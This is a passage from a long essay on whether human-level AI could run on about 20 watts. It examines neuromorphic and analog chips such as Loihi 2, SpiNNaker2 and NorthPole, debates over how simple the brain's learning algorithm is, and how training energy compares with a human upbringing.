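Hinton offered this as a possibility. By the calculations above, a digital machine needs about 100 watts to read a trillion four-bit parameters 6.7 times a second, which is far too much for a phone. But it can read an 8 GB model on less than 2 watts, and the model can still be copied. This suggests that giving up copying is worthwhile only if intelligence needs far more parameters than that, or uses them far more often. Engineers may also find ways to correct for the differences between analog chips, so that copying loses only a little accuracy.

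### A thousand times the power

Byrnes can still reply that electricity is cheap, even for a machine that draws 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the brain's power. In the prize discussion he added that the world would run out of graphics chips long before it ran out of electricity to power them.

Cannell largely agreed, but said that energy matters a great deal for robots, which have to carry their power supply, and that it would limit how many such minds could exist. He put the world's entire energy production at less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million minds at 20 kilowatts each. That limit is still far above the first few thousand minds, which would already worry some people.

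A phone's battery and cooling limit how much power it can use, so cheap electricity doesn't help. A typical battery holds 15 to 20 watt-hours, and a 20-kilowatt load would drain it in about three seconds. A phone that drew only 4 watts could do the same work, but 5,000 times more slowly. It would take 83 minutes to match one second of human thought, and more than four and a half years to match an eight-hour working day.

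A larger machine can draw more power, so it can use more energy per operation. If the algorithm needs as many operations as the brain performs, a 450-watt gaming card can use about 20 times as much energy per operation as the brain. A 20-watt laptop has to match the brain's efficiency, and a 4-watt phone has to be five times as efficient.

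## Neuromorphic chips and analog in-memory computing

The brain stores memories in the same synapses it computes with, and most of its neurons are silent at any moment. Since the 1980s, engineers have built chips that copy one or both of these features, hoping to match the brain's low power use. Their results are the most direct test so far of whether brain-like efficiency is possible in silicon.

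Most neuromorphic chips are digital. They place many small memories beside many small processors, and some chips compute only when a signal arrives. Analog in-memory chips store each parameter as a physical property of a component and use electric currents to do the arithmetic. Both designs are meant to avoid the von Neumann bottleneck, the constant traffic between memory and processor in an ordinary computer.

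### Chips that wait for a signal

Suppose that 100 neurons feed into another neuron and only five of them fire. A graphics chip normally does all 100 multiplications, 95 of them by zero. A spiking chip does only the five that matter. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 works roughly like this:

1. Each of its 120 cores holds a group of neurons in its own memory, along with the strengths of the synapses that lead to them.
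2. When a message arrives from another neuron, the core looks up the synapses it affects and adds their strengths to the running totals of the receiving neurons.
3. A neuron whose total passes a threshold sends a message of its own. The others send nothing.
4. A core that receives no messages has almost no work to do, though it still draws some power.

Messages can also carry a number, which lets the chip run networks that don't use spikes.

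SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, does a similar job in software on 152 small Arm processors per chip. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons and handle 1.8 billion synaptic events a second. The brain handles about 70 trillion a second, so matching it would take almost 39,000 chips. Each chip draws up to a quarter of a watt before it does any work, so together they would draw up to nearly 10 kilowatts while idle.

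The largest spiking machines are no closer to the brain's efficiency. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two. Intel's Hala Point, which Sandia National Laboratories received in 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, and Intel rates it at up to 2,600 watts. China's Darwin Monkey has more than two billion neurons and 100 billion synapses, and draws about 2,000 watts. A human brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as Darwin Monkey, and 1,000 Darwin Monkeys would draw about two megawatts, 100,000 times the power of a brain. Intel says Hala Point at full capacity runs 20 times faster than biological neurons, but that closes little of the gap. These figures also describe only the machines' capacity, and don't show that they can do anything useful with it.

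### Language models on spiking chips

The first language model to run on a neuromorphic chip was small. In *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Chip* (2023), Nazeer, Schöne and colleagues removed 95% of the connections from a three-layer network so that it would fit. SpiNNaker2 drew 0.39 watts and used 0.065 joules for a test that took 1.19 joules on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, but was more than eight times slower.

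Both chips reached a perplexity of 81, roughly equivalent to choosing the next word from 81 equally likely ones. OpenAI's GPT-2 had scored about 18 on the same kind of text in 2019.

The energy saving also depended on the A100 processing only one input at a time. In a second task, recognising hand gestures, SpiNNaker2 used a third as much energy as the A100 when each processed one recording at a time, but twice as much when each processed six together.

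*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes running a much larger model, with 370 million parameters, on 24 Loihi 2 chips. Apart from a scaling factor, every parameter in the model's main layers is −1, 0 or 1, so the chips can add, subtract or skip inputs instead of multiplying them by parameters. They produced 41.5 tokens a second at 0.405 joules per token, or about 17 watts.

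By comparison, Qwen2, an ordinary language model with 500 million parameters, used 0.8 to 1.2 joules per token on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, and ran about a third as fast as the Loihi model. But Qwen2 is a much better model. It averaged 51% on six multiple-choice tests, while the Loihi model averaged 40% and guessing would give about 33%. The Loihi model's score came from a simulation on a graphics chip. Its first and last layers, which translate between words and numbers, were not on the Loihi chips, and adding them would take about seven more chips.

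The Loihi system is still much less energy-efficient than the brain. It used its parameters about 15 billion times a second on 17 watts, or 0.9 billion times per joule, whereas the brain gets about 3.5 trillion synaptic events from a joule. Much of the loss occurs because each chip holds one block of the network and has to wait for the block before it, so only one of the 24 chips works at a time. When the system processes a prompt instead of generating text, all 24 can work at once on different tokens, and the energy falls to 0.0037 joules per token. That is within a factor of about 35 of the brain's efficiency, if one use of a parameter counts as one synaptic event.

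Abreu and colleagues first tested a single chip and estimated from it that the whole system would use 0.059 joules per token. The measured figure was nearly seven times higher. They expect further work to bring it down towards the estimate, but the difference is a reason to be careful with estimates scaled up from one chip.

*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a version of the same model whose neurons are silent more often, so it needs only about 20% of the multiplications. This version would use an estimated 5.4 times less energy per token on the Loihi system, but nobody has yet measured this on the chips.

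### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole chip does not use the spikes of earlier neuromorphic designs, but it still places memory beside the arithmetic units. Each chip has 256 cores, each with 0.75 megabytes of its own memory. To run a language model, a system of NorthPole cards loads the parameters once and keeps them in place. Each layer of the model sits on its own card, and a token passes from card to card as a short list of numbers. The system handles requests from many users at once to keep every card busy.

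Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues (2024), in *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole*, tested a model with 3 billion parameters on 16 NorthPole cards. The cards drew 672 watts and generated 28,356 tokens a second for 28 users, or about 0.024 joules per token. Rounding the parameters to four bits reduced accuracy only slightly. The rounded model solved 29% of a set of Python programming problems when given ten attempts at each, compared with 30% for the original on a graphics chip.

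IBM's headline figure was that NorthPole produced 72.7 times as many tokens per joule as an H100 when NorthPole served 28 people and the H100 served one. Against Nvidia's smaller L4 chip serving 64 people, NorthPole produced 2.2 times as many. Both ratios are approximate because the researchers could not measure the graphics chips' power at each batch size and used one fixed figure for each chip.

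A phone or laptop has one user, so the most relevant comparison would be between machines serving one user each. Appuswamy and colleagues don't report it, but it can be roughly estimated. NorthPole gives each user a token about every millisecond. If it did the same for a single user while drawing 672 watts, each token would take about 0.7 joules, compared with the 1.7 joules the H100 used. NorthPole's true advantage might be larger, since idle cards draw less power. Its manufacturing process is also much older than the H100's, which makes the result more impressive.

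In 2025 IBM moved up to a model with 8 billion parameters. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system used 84 cards in six servers and drew 10 kilowatts in total. The model averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, against 56.4 for the original. At full load the system used about a joule per token, including the servers' energy.

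The 3-billion-parameter model needed so many cards because the fast memory that makes NorthPole efficient takes up a lot of chip area. A chip of 800 square millimetres, about as large as chips get, holds 224 megabytes. A single card holds only one layer of the model and draws about 42 watts, twice the power of a brain. IBM has worked out how to spread a 120-billion-parameter model over 440 cards but has not reported running it.

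### Multiplying with Ohm's law

Analog chips can pack parameters more tightly because the memory also does the arithmetic. An analog array is a grid of wires with a memory device at each crossing. The chip applies the inputs to the rows as voltages, and each device's conductance (how easily it carries current) represents one parameter, or weight. By Ohm's law, the current through a device is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents in a column add together.

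Suppose the inputs are 2 and 1 and the weights are 5 and 20. The chip represents the inputs as 0.2 and 0.1 volts and the weights as 5 and 20 microsiemens, a unit of conductance. The current at the bottom of the column is

0.2 V × 5 µS + 0.1 V × 20 µS = 1 µA + 2 µA = 3 µA.

If each microamp stands for 10, the column's 3 microamps represent 30, the correct result for 2 × 5 + 1 × 20. At the same time, a second column with weights of 15 and 5 receives the same inputs and produces 3.5 microamps, or 35. A grid of 512 rows and 512 columns does 262,144 multiplications in one step without moving any of the weights.

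A conductance can't be negative, so a chip needs extra devices for negative weights. It can send the positive and negative parts down separate wires and subtract one current from the other.

### What erodes the analog gain

If the device at 20 microsiemens slips to 19, the column delivers 2.9 microamps, and the answer is 29 instead of 30. A digital memory would keep the weight exact. Analog chips make such errors because they can't set each conductance perfectly, their wires have resistance, and their circuits add noise. In phase-change memory, which IBM used in its earlier analog chips, the weights also drift because the material keeps settling after the chip has set it.

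The newest measurements come from a chip that IBM and Micron built by bonding a processor onto the kind of stacked flash memory found in phones. Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *3D-NAND-CIM*, set each weight to one of 16 levels (four bits). With all errors combined, the results were about as precise as digital ones with three-bit weights, and the typical error was 4% of the largest output.

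They then ran an image classifier with 11 million weights, using the chip for the weight multiplications and an ordinary computer for the other steps. It sorted pictures into 10 categories with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 96.4% in ordinary software. With 100 categories, its accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 79.8% in software, so the same imprecision reduced accuracy more on the harder task.

Converting each column's current back into a number takes up most of the chip's space. The chip has to do this because the rest of the computer is digital. In the IBM and Micron chip, the current repeatedly fills a tiny capacitor while a counter records how many times. The chip can lose the charge left over at the end of a step, so Narayanan and colleagues improved accuracy by carrying it over to the next. These converters and the other supporting circuits take up about 5 square millimetres, compared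 with a quarter of a square millimetre for the memory they serve.

Conversion also takes energy. The chip performs about 2.1 trillion multiplications per joule, which is no better than an H100 at its peak. It saves energy by multiplying weights where they are stored instead of fetching them from memory. For a single user, fetching a four-bit weight from efficient memory takes about 15 picojoules, roughly 30 times the half a picojoule this chip uses to store and multiply it. Most of that advantage would disappear in a data centre that shares each fetch among dozens of users.

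IBM's two analog chips from 2023 were more energy-efficient, at about 5 trillion and 10 trillion multiplications per joule, but they held far fewer weights. The one that ran speech recognition had 66,000 per square millimetre, compared with 4.8 million in the new chip. A digital in-memory chip from 2026 in the same comparison performs about 31 trillion multiplications per joule at full eight-bit precision. However, it holds only about 130,000 weights, and its efficiency figure excludes the energy needed to load new ones.

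A density of 4.8 million weights per square millimetre is still low for a language model. A model with 8 billion parameters would need about 1,600 square millimetres, twice the area of a NorthPole chip. A hundred trillion weights, one for each of the brain's synapses, would cover 20 square metres. The memory alone would take up only about one square metre of that, and Narayanan and colleagues expect to shrink the supporting circuits considerably.

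Flash keeps its weights well. In 2013 Hasler and Marr reported in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* that the voltage stored in a similar device typically falls by no more than 100 microvolts in ten years. But writing is slow, because the chip has to erase a whole block and then set the devices one by one. Rewriting also wears flash out, and the two problems together make it a poor choice for a model that has to learn. Olin-Ammentorp notes that researchers have built resistive memories, another analog type, with many levels, long life or good stability, but have struggled to combine all three in one commercial-scale system.

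### Models that tolerate noise

Software can make up for some of the imprecision. In 2025 Julian Büchel and colleagues at IBM retrained existing language models with simulated analog noise, so that they learned to work despite it. Models of up to 3.8 billion parameters then did about as well as ordinary versions with four-bit weights. No analog chip has room for a model of that size. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a language model from 2019, on a real analog chip. ALBERT suits a small chip because all its layers share the same weights.

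This work bears on Hinton's idea of mortal computation, in which each network works only on the chip it learned on. IBM's researchers train a network once and then write it to chips that all differ slightly. So far they have copied only small networks onto analog hardware, and the copies lose some accuracy.

Language models also need a kind of memory that flash can't provide. As a model writes, it stores a record of every earlier token and uses all of these records to choose the next token, a step called attention. The records change with every token, so flash would be too slow and would soon wear out. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) describes another problem with attention. The model compares each new token with every earlier one, so a chip that converts every result to a digital number needs more and more conversions as the text grows.

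In 2025, Nathan Leroux and colleagues proposed a design to avoid both problems. It keeps the records in gain cells, which store a value as a small electric charge that the chip can rewrite quickly. One array compares the new token with the earlier ones and passes the results to a second array without first converting them to digital numbers. The second array then combines the matching records. The design required a simpler formula than usual for weighing the matches.

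In simulations by Leroux and colleagues, a model adapted to the design performed about as well as GPT-2, and attention used up to 10,000 times less energy than on a graphics chip. They did not build a complete chip. The energy figure covers only attention, and a full model would still need hardware to store and multiply its weights.

### The largest model on 20 watts

The table lists the systems that researchers have measured. In every row but the first, the last column compares the network's accuracy with its accuracy before researchers adapted it to the chip.

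| System | Model | Power | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SpiNNaker2 chip, 2023 | Small word predictor | 0.39 watts | None against the same pruned network on an A100 |
| IBM and Micron's analog chip, 2026 | Image classifier, 11 million parameters | about 0.7 watts | 0.4 to 3.2 points lower |
| 24 Loihi 2 chips, 2025 | Language model, 370 million parameters | 17 watts | None in simulation |
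| 16 NorthPole cards, 2024 | Language model, 3 billion parameters | 672 watts, cards only | 0.8 points lower |
| 84 NorthPole cards, 2025 | Language model, 8 billion parameters | 10,000 watts, with servers | None |

The largest model that any of these systems ran on 20 watts or less has 370 million parameters. Storing Byrnes's lower limit for a person's knowledge would take 22 to 40 billion, about 60 to 110 times as many. Ordinary chips do better at this power. The Jetson in the Loihi experiment ran a larger and more capable model on about 13 watts, and its 8 gigabytes of memory could hold one several times larger than that.

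Neuromorphic hardware doesn't yet support the claim that engineers could build a general intelligence that runs on 20 watts, though these results don't refute it either. Silicon can copy some features of the brain's design, but so far this has cut energy use only by a factor of two or three compared with conventional chips that are used efficiently. It has not produced anything close to the brain's ability at the same power.

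### Why graphics chips are still ahead

In 2013, Hasler and Marr thought that with more research a system on the scale of the human brain was "quite possible", and that analog chips with features of about 10 nanometres could potentially match the efficiency of biology. They put that efficiency at 100 million to a billion times the limit for digital chips. Their estimate assumes that neurons do far more computation than a count of synaptic events would suggest. The processor in IBM and Micron's chip is made with a 14-nanometre process, close to the scale they considered, and does about as much arithmetic per joule as a graphics chip.

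One reason is that digital chips became more efficient. Their designers found that neural networks work well with eight-bit or even four-bit numbers, which take much less energy to multiply. Olin-Ammentorp notes that this reduced the expected advantage of analog arithmetic, but not the energy needed to convert between analog and digital signals. He thinks analog chips can succeed only if they avoid most conversions or use less energy for each one, for example by representing a number as the timing of a pulse instead of its size.

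Software is another obstacle. To put their model on Loihi 2, Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for each type of neuron. The chip had no ready way to calculate a square root or a standard S-shaped function, so they built both from small tables of stored values. Even adding up the activity of a layer required special neurons that received input from all the others. On a graphics chip, each of these operations takes a line or two of already optimised code.

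The savings from spikes also depend on hardware that can skip the silent neurons, and most researchers develop their models on hardware that can't. In *SymbolicLight V1* (2026), a spiking language model with 194 million parameters ran four times slower on a graphics card than a GPT-2 model of similar size and, by a rough estimate, used about three times as much energy per token. A researcher comparing the two on that card would have little reason to continue with spikes. An ordinary model with few silent neurons, in turn, gains little from a spiking chip.

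Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, write that industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, nearly all of it in one kind of model running on graphics chips. They accept that scaling up current methods may well keep producing gains, but they want more work on alternatives in case progress stalls, including chips that compute only when something changes.

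Neuromorphic computing and mainstream AI show signs of converging. Scholze and colleagues concede that neuromorphic demonstrations still lag behind mainstream AI, but point out that newer language models increasingly work in ways that suit their chip. For instance, graphics chips are poorly suited to mixture-of-experts models with very many small experts. If this trend continues, neuromorphic chips might gain an advantage without anyone having to switch to spiking models.

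### Memory and learning

Olin-Ammentorp thinks his own field has concentrated on the wrong problem. Large companies are already making arithmetic more efficient as fast as they can, so he wants neuromorphic engineers to work on cheap, dense memory placed beside the processor, and on chips that can learn from experience.

NorthPole's results support Olin-Ammentorp on memory. Appuswamy and colleagues attribute its performance mainly to the speed of its on-chip memory and only secondarily to its low-precision arithmetic. NorthPole's main limitation is memory capacity, since it needs 84 cards for a model that would fit on a good phone. Olin-Ammentorp suggests storing long-term knowledge that rarely changes in flash, which manufacturers can keep stacking higher, and recording recent experience in more durable kinds of memory.

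He starts his argument about learning by comparing energy use. Training a language model with 10 billion parameters takes about as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years, and the model then stops learning. A person learns continuously and changes only the connections that matter. No known method does this well for large language models. Analog arrays might help because some can directly measure how much each input affects an output, which a digital chip has to calculate from stored results.

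The experiments so far are small. In *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (2024), a chip trained a spiking network while drawing less than half a watt, compared with 13.5 watts for an RTX 4070 graphics card. The researchers caution that they shared the workstation with other users and could not precisely measure the card's power. Olin-Ammentorp complains that too many demonstrations still rely on MNIST, a 30-year-old collection of handwritten digits, which is far too easy a test to show that a method would work for modern AI.

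A human-level AI has to learn new work, so a phone or laptop that ran one would need something like the hardware Olin-Ammentorp describes. An AI on that hardware would also be harder to control. He warns that if users can change what a system has learned, malicious users could train away its makers' restrictions.

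## Whether the brain's method can be found and written as software

Even a perfect brain-like chip would still need software. The brain proves that some method produces general intelligence on 20 watts, but not that anyone can find that method. People who expect small machines to achieve general intelligence therefore have to argue that the brain's method is simple enough for people to discover.

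### A design that fits in 750 megabytes

People who think the brain's method can be found and written as software usually start with the genome. Its 3 billion letters hold about 750 megabytes, which also have to cover the liver, the skin and the rest of the body. Based on the usual synapse count, the brain can store at least 59 TB, about 80,000 times as much, so genes can't list a baby's connections one by one. They can only supply rules for growing a brain and for changing it with experience, and those rules take up less space than a phone's operating system.

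In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 megabytes. He assigned half of that to the brain and thought a million lines of code could hold the same information. In the discussion under *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a life scientist objects to calling most DNA junk, because some stretches control genes hundreds of thousands of letters away. If so, the estimate for the genome could rise towards its full 750 megabytes, but no higher.

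The biologist PZ Myers replied to Kurzweil that the genome is not a blueprint. Genes make proteins, and a brain results from how those proteins interact inside living cells, which supply much of the machinery, so nobody could grow a brain from the sequence alone. Steven Byrnes answers this kind of objection by pointing out that the genome also specifies the cell's machinery, so the machinery adds little design information. He thinks the chemical marks that cells attach to DNA add much less information than the DNA itself.

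A harder version of the objection concerns the language in which the design is written. A gene only has to specify a chain of amino acids, and physics folds the chain into a working protein. A programmer gets no such help. In information theory, a description in one language can be converted into another at a fixed extra cost:

length as software ≤ length of the genome + length of a program that simulates the cell's chemistry.

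The laws of physics are short, so the simulator might be short too, but it would run far too slowly to be useful. The genome therefore limits how long a description of the newborn brain has to be, but not how much computing the description takes to run or how long people would need to find a version that runs quickly. Byrnes doesn't expect anyone to discover the method by studying DNA, or regard the genome's size as his best argument.

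Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes tightens the limit. In 2005 an international consortium counted about 35 million single-letter differences between them. Roughly half arose on the human side, and a list of those would take a few tens of megabytes. Most have no known effect. The difference in mental ability between the two species therefore probably didn't require a large amount of new design.

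### One cortex, many skills

Byrnes gives more weight to the structure of the cortex. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), he defends "cortical uniformity", the hypothesis that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. The human cortex has about 100 million similar units, most with six layers of neurons.

The match isn't exact. Some older parts of the cortex have only three layers, the visual cortex of primates can have more than six, and regions differ in their cells and their connections to the rest of the brain. Byrnes compares these differences to the settings of a single learning program. He points out that the transition from three-layer to six-layer cortex is gradual. A neural network can keep working while a programmer gradually shrinks some of its layers, but two unrelated programs, such as one that sorts lists and one that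 solves logic puzzles, have no useful versions halfway between them.

Experiments on animals support him. In 2000 Mriganka Sur and his colleagues reported an experiment in which they rerouted visual signals in newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, which normally handles sound. It developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do, although their arrangement was less orderly. Similarly, the visual cortex of people born blind can respond to braille.

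If the regions start out alike, they must come to do different jobs through learning. Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, becomes useful only as it learns. The brainstem and the hypothalamus work from birth. He acknowledges that a brain could learn everything from scratch and still be complicated, for example if it had 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. His case for a simple method therefore depends on uniformity as well as on learning.

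Byrnes also argues from what people can learn, and he considers this argument, too, stronger than the one from the genome's size. Our ancestors on the savannah gained nothing from a talent for rocket engineering, yet their descendants can learn it with the same brain design. An algorithm that can do this can't contain much specialised knowledge of rockets, so it must rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns recur and that large things consist of smaller ones. Byrnes doesn't see how such an algorithm could be impossibly complicated.

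Farming is a weaker example, as one of his readers pointed out. Hunter-gatherers had long burned land to attract game and encouraged the plants they wanted to eat, so the first farmers were extending old skills. Rocket engineering also grew out of older skills over many generations. These histories make the gap between life on the savannah and later skills look smaller, but the brain's learning method still had to work at every step.

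### A missing teacher

Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory puts more emphasis on what animals are born with. The laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome* describes how DNA encodes useful structure in the brain before any learning, including circuits primed for language, and covers efforts to give AI a similar head start. If Zador is right, an engineer would have to copy some of this inborn structure as well as a general learning method.

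The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone accepts that the cortex is fairly uniform but thinks the complexity lies elsewhere. In Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, he divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and the training signals that determine what a system learns. He thinks the field has largely mastered the first two and has barely explored training signals.

Following Byrnes, Marblestone suggests that the brainstem and hypothalamus act as a built-in teacher, rewarding a young animal for behaviour that will help it later, long before it could learn from success or failure at survival. Humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure. A young songbird's dopamine neurons fire according to how closely each note matches the song it has memorised from an older bird, but they stop responding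 this way when the bird sings to a mate.

A 2023 study that Marblestone cites found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the detail that evolved in the brain were in the circuits that train the rest of it. To work out the human version of these circuits, Marblestone would want several very large brain-mapping projects, which he expects to take more than a few years.

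An AI would not need all of these signals. Byrnes notes that some part of the brain's program specifies which muscles to contract when vomiting, and engineers can ignore it. But nobody has a list of the inborn rewards that make a child curious enough to become a scientist. If there are many, the method could fit in 750 megabytes and still take decades to work out.

### Evolution as a search

Evolution made a huge number of attempts on the way to human intelligence, which weakens the optimists' argument that the method can't be very hard to find because evolution found it without understanding anything. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago, or about 300,000 generations. If each generation had 100,000 members, natural selection tested 30 billion brains. At 20 watts for 25 years each, those brains would have used about 130,000 terawatt-hours, roughly four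 years of the world's present electricity generation. The search also started from an ape's brain, which had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

Some people therefore compare evolution to a learning algorithm trained on millions of lifetimes instead of one. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes accepts that the brain's architecture and settings contain some fine-tuning, but thinks a small team of programmers could match that tuning by trial and error. Evolution had to wait a generation to test each change and could select only for survival and reproduction, whereas a programmer can choose what to change and measure the result within hours.

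Jacob Cannell adds that the genome is too small for evolution to have stored much of what might have been learned in those lifetimes. But a short answer can still take a long search to find, as with the combination of a safe.

Evolution's success is also questionable as evidence because, as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012, only an intelligent species can ask how hard intelligence was to evolve. Even if intelligence arises on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks lives on such a planet. Crows reduce this problem a little, because their ancestors split from ours more than 300 million years ago and they evolved flexible problem-solving separately. Evolution has therefore reached that level more than once, though it has produced language, science and engineering only once.

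### A century of neuroscience

The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, quotes the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay telling colleagues that her field "is not delivering", since it still has no general theory of the brain after more than 100 years. Byrnes concedes much of this. He says there are dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do, and that the simulations based on them are toys. If any theory were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that reasons and invents.

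He nevertheless argued in June 2025 that a fairly simple learning algorithm, far more powerful than today's language models, remains to be discovered. He guessed that this would take 5 to 25 years. He expected that once researchers understood the outline, they would quickly find the details in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already published.

One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies rarely arrive many years later than they could have, but he cites wheeled suitcases and the original Bitcoin as examples that did. Michael Nielsen gives a scientific precedent in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, part of his book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. The diversity of living things looked hopelessly complicated until the theory of natural selection explained it.

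Byrnes also mentioned the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had then gone unsolved for more than 160 years, despite a million-dollar prize. He argued that a problem can take a very long time to solve without having a complicated answer, since many proofs look elegant in hindsight. He expected language models to remain research tools, like search engines, and not to find the next method themselves. Language models have since settled some open problems in mathematics, but a computer can check those proofs, whereas checking a theory of the cortex requires building the system and training it.

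Given neuroscience's record, one reader of the 2025 essay saw no reason to expect a better approach within ten years if language models fell short of general intelligence, and found that reassuring. Another replied that computing power had only just become cheap enough for many researchers to run experiments on the scale of a human life. This second reader estimated that the brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations while a person grows up. That much computing cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Even so, the second reader thought cheap computing alone justified no more than about a 25% chance of success within ten years.

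### Scale or a missing method

The strongest opposition to Byrnes came from readers who think researchers already have the essential method. One pointed out that several language model designs, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, work differently from the standard transformer but perform about as well. The reader took this as a sign that the amount of computing and data probably matters more than any missing trick. The reader also suspected that people are biased toward imagining the brain's unknown method as more elegant, because they know every component of a transformer and find it messy.

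Another reader replied that the designs might share a limit because they all learn mainly by predicting text. Byrnes adds that methods can differ in how much they gain from more computing, as transformers and an older design did in a 2020 comparison.

Cannell uses the same biological facts as Byrnes to argue that scale matters most. Few genes separate us from chimpanzees, and the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain, so he concludes there was no special invention to find. In his view, people surpassed other apes because they had larger brains, spent longer learning, and eventually had language, which let each generation start from what the last one knew. In 2022 he proposed that intelligence depends mainly on the total computing a system does while it learns, which he put at about 10¹⁷ operations for a honeybee, 2 × 10²² for a raven and 10²⁵ for a person.

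OpenAI's GPT-4 fits this theory poorly. Its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice Cannell's figure for a person, but when it came out in 2023 it could not do the range of work that a capable person can. Cannell had allowed that new algorithms might be necessary, and said that computing power only sets an upper limit on what a system can do, so the remaining disagreement is about how large the missing ideas are.

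Since then, scale and better training have taken language models further than Byrnes expected. He had written that their ability comes almost entirely from imitating human text, so existing human knowledge naturally limits it. One reader asked why a model couldn't pass that limit by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check, and models have now done this in mathematics. Byrnes's own test was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help, which is much harder to practise.

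Which side is right affects how easily human-level AI could run on a laptop. If scale is what counts, the first human-level AI may need a data centre, and researchers would then have to shrink it. If Byrnes is right, the method itself would need little hardware. The success of large models is stronger evidence that somebody will build human-level AI than that anybody will run it on 20 watts.

### The energy of an upbringing

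The brain's 20 watts is the power needed to run a mind, and making one takes energy too. A year has 8,766 hours, so a brain that grows up and learns for 25 years uses

20 W × 25 × 8,766 hours ≈ 4.4 megawatt-hours (MWh).

The whole body, at 100 watts, uses about 22 MWh over 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp prefers this figure to the smaller one for the brain alone because a person gathers experience with the whole body. That much electricity would cost about $2,200 at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour.

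His estimate that a 10-billion-parameter model takes about as much energy to train depends on how much text the model is trained on. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens and reported using 1.46 million H100 chip-hours. At 700 watts each, the chips would have used about 1,000 MWh. The largest version, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.8 million chip-hours. Companies seldom publish such figures for their newest models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI used 310,000 MWh to train Grok 4, released in 2025.

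| What it covers | Energy | Number of 22 MWh upbringings |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain for 25 years | 4.4 MWh | 0.2 |
| One human body for 25 years | 22 MWh | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | about 1,000 MWh | about 50 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | about 21,600 MWh | about 1,000 |
| Grok 4 | about 310,000 MWh | about 14,000 |

The Llama figures leave out cooling and the rest of the servers, and none of the model figures includes failed experiments. A large model learns more facts, in more languages, than any one person does, but current training methods still use far more energy than a child does.

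Evolution is more like the whole history of AI research than like one training run. Every baby inherits the same basic design, tested over billions of earlier lives, just as every new model starts from methods that researchers have already worked out. Anyone who defends the machines by adding evolution to the human side of the comparison would therefore also have to add the history of AI research to the machine side. Engineers would need resources comparable to evolution's only if they had to find the design by a similar search.

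Another of Byrnes's readers objected that even the right algorithm would achieve little without years of attention from adults, and knew of no brilliant person who had grown up without human company. Byrnes replied that curious children teach themselves a great deal, and that deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar when they had none to learn. He thinks a simulated world with blocks to stack, plus access to the internet, would probably be enough for an AI. Whether it learned from adults or from the internet, the AI would draw on what people had already discovered, as language models do when they train on human-written text.

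A person learns from far fewer words than a large language model does. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 270 million in 25 years. At two tokens per word, Llama 3.1 was trained on more than 25,000 times as many. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, so counting only words exaggerates the difference, but a gap this large is good evidence that the brain learns in a way that engineers have yet to match.

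Carl Shulman has suggested that part of the difference comes from how long each learner can train. Under the scaling laws for language models, a network as large as the brain should train for the equivalent of millions of years, but an animal would die before it could use what it had learned. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts it is the main explanation. He thinks the brain's memory is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests, and he notes that people's skills level off well within a lifetime.

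He expects that if somebody finds the method he imagines, researchers will train an adult-level mind in a couple of weeks on about ten H100s. Those chips would use roughly 2.4 MWh, about half of what a brain uses in 25 years. No existing system comes close, so the figure is only as reliable as his guess about the algorithm.

### Copies of an expensive mind

A laptop that runs a trained model doesn't supply the energy that went into training it. If 130,000 people ran copies of a model that took as much energy to train as the largest Llama 3.1, each copy's share of the training energy would be about 166 kilowatt-hours, slightly less than a 20-watt laptop running continuously uses in a year. Parents can't divide the energy used to raise a child this way, because each child has to learn everything from the beginning.

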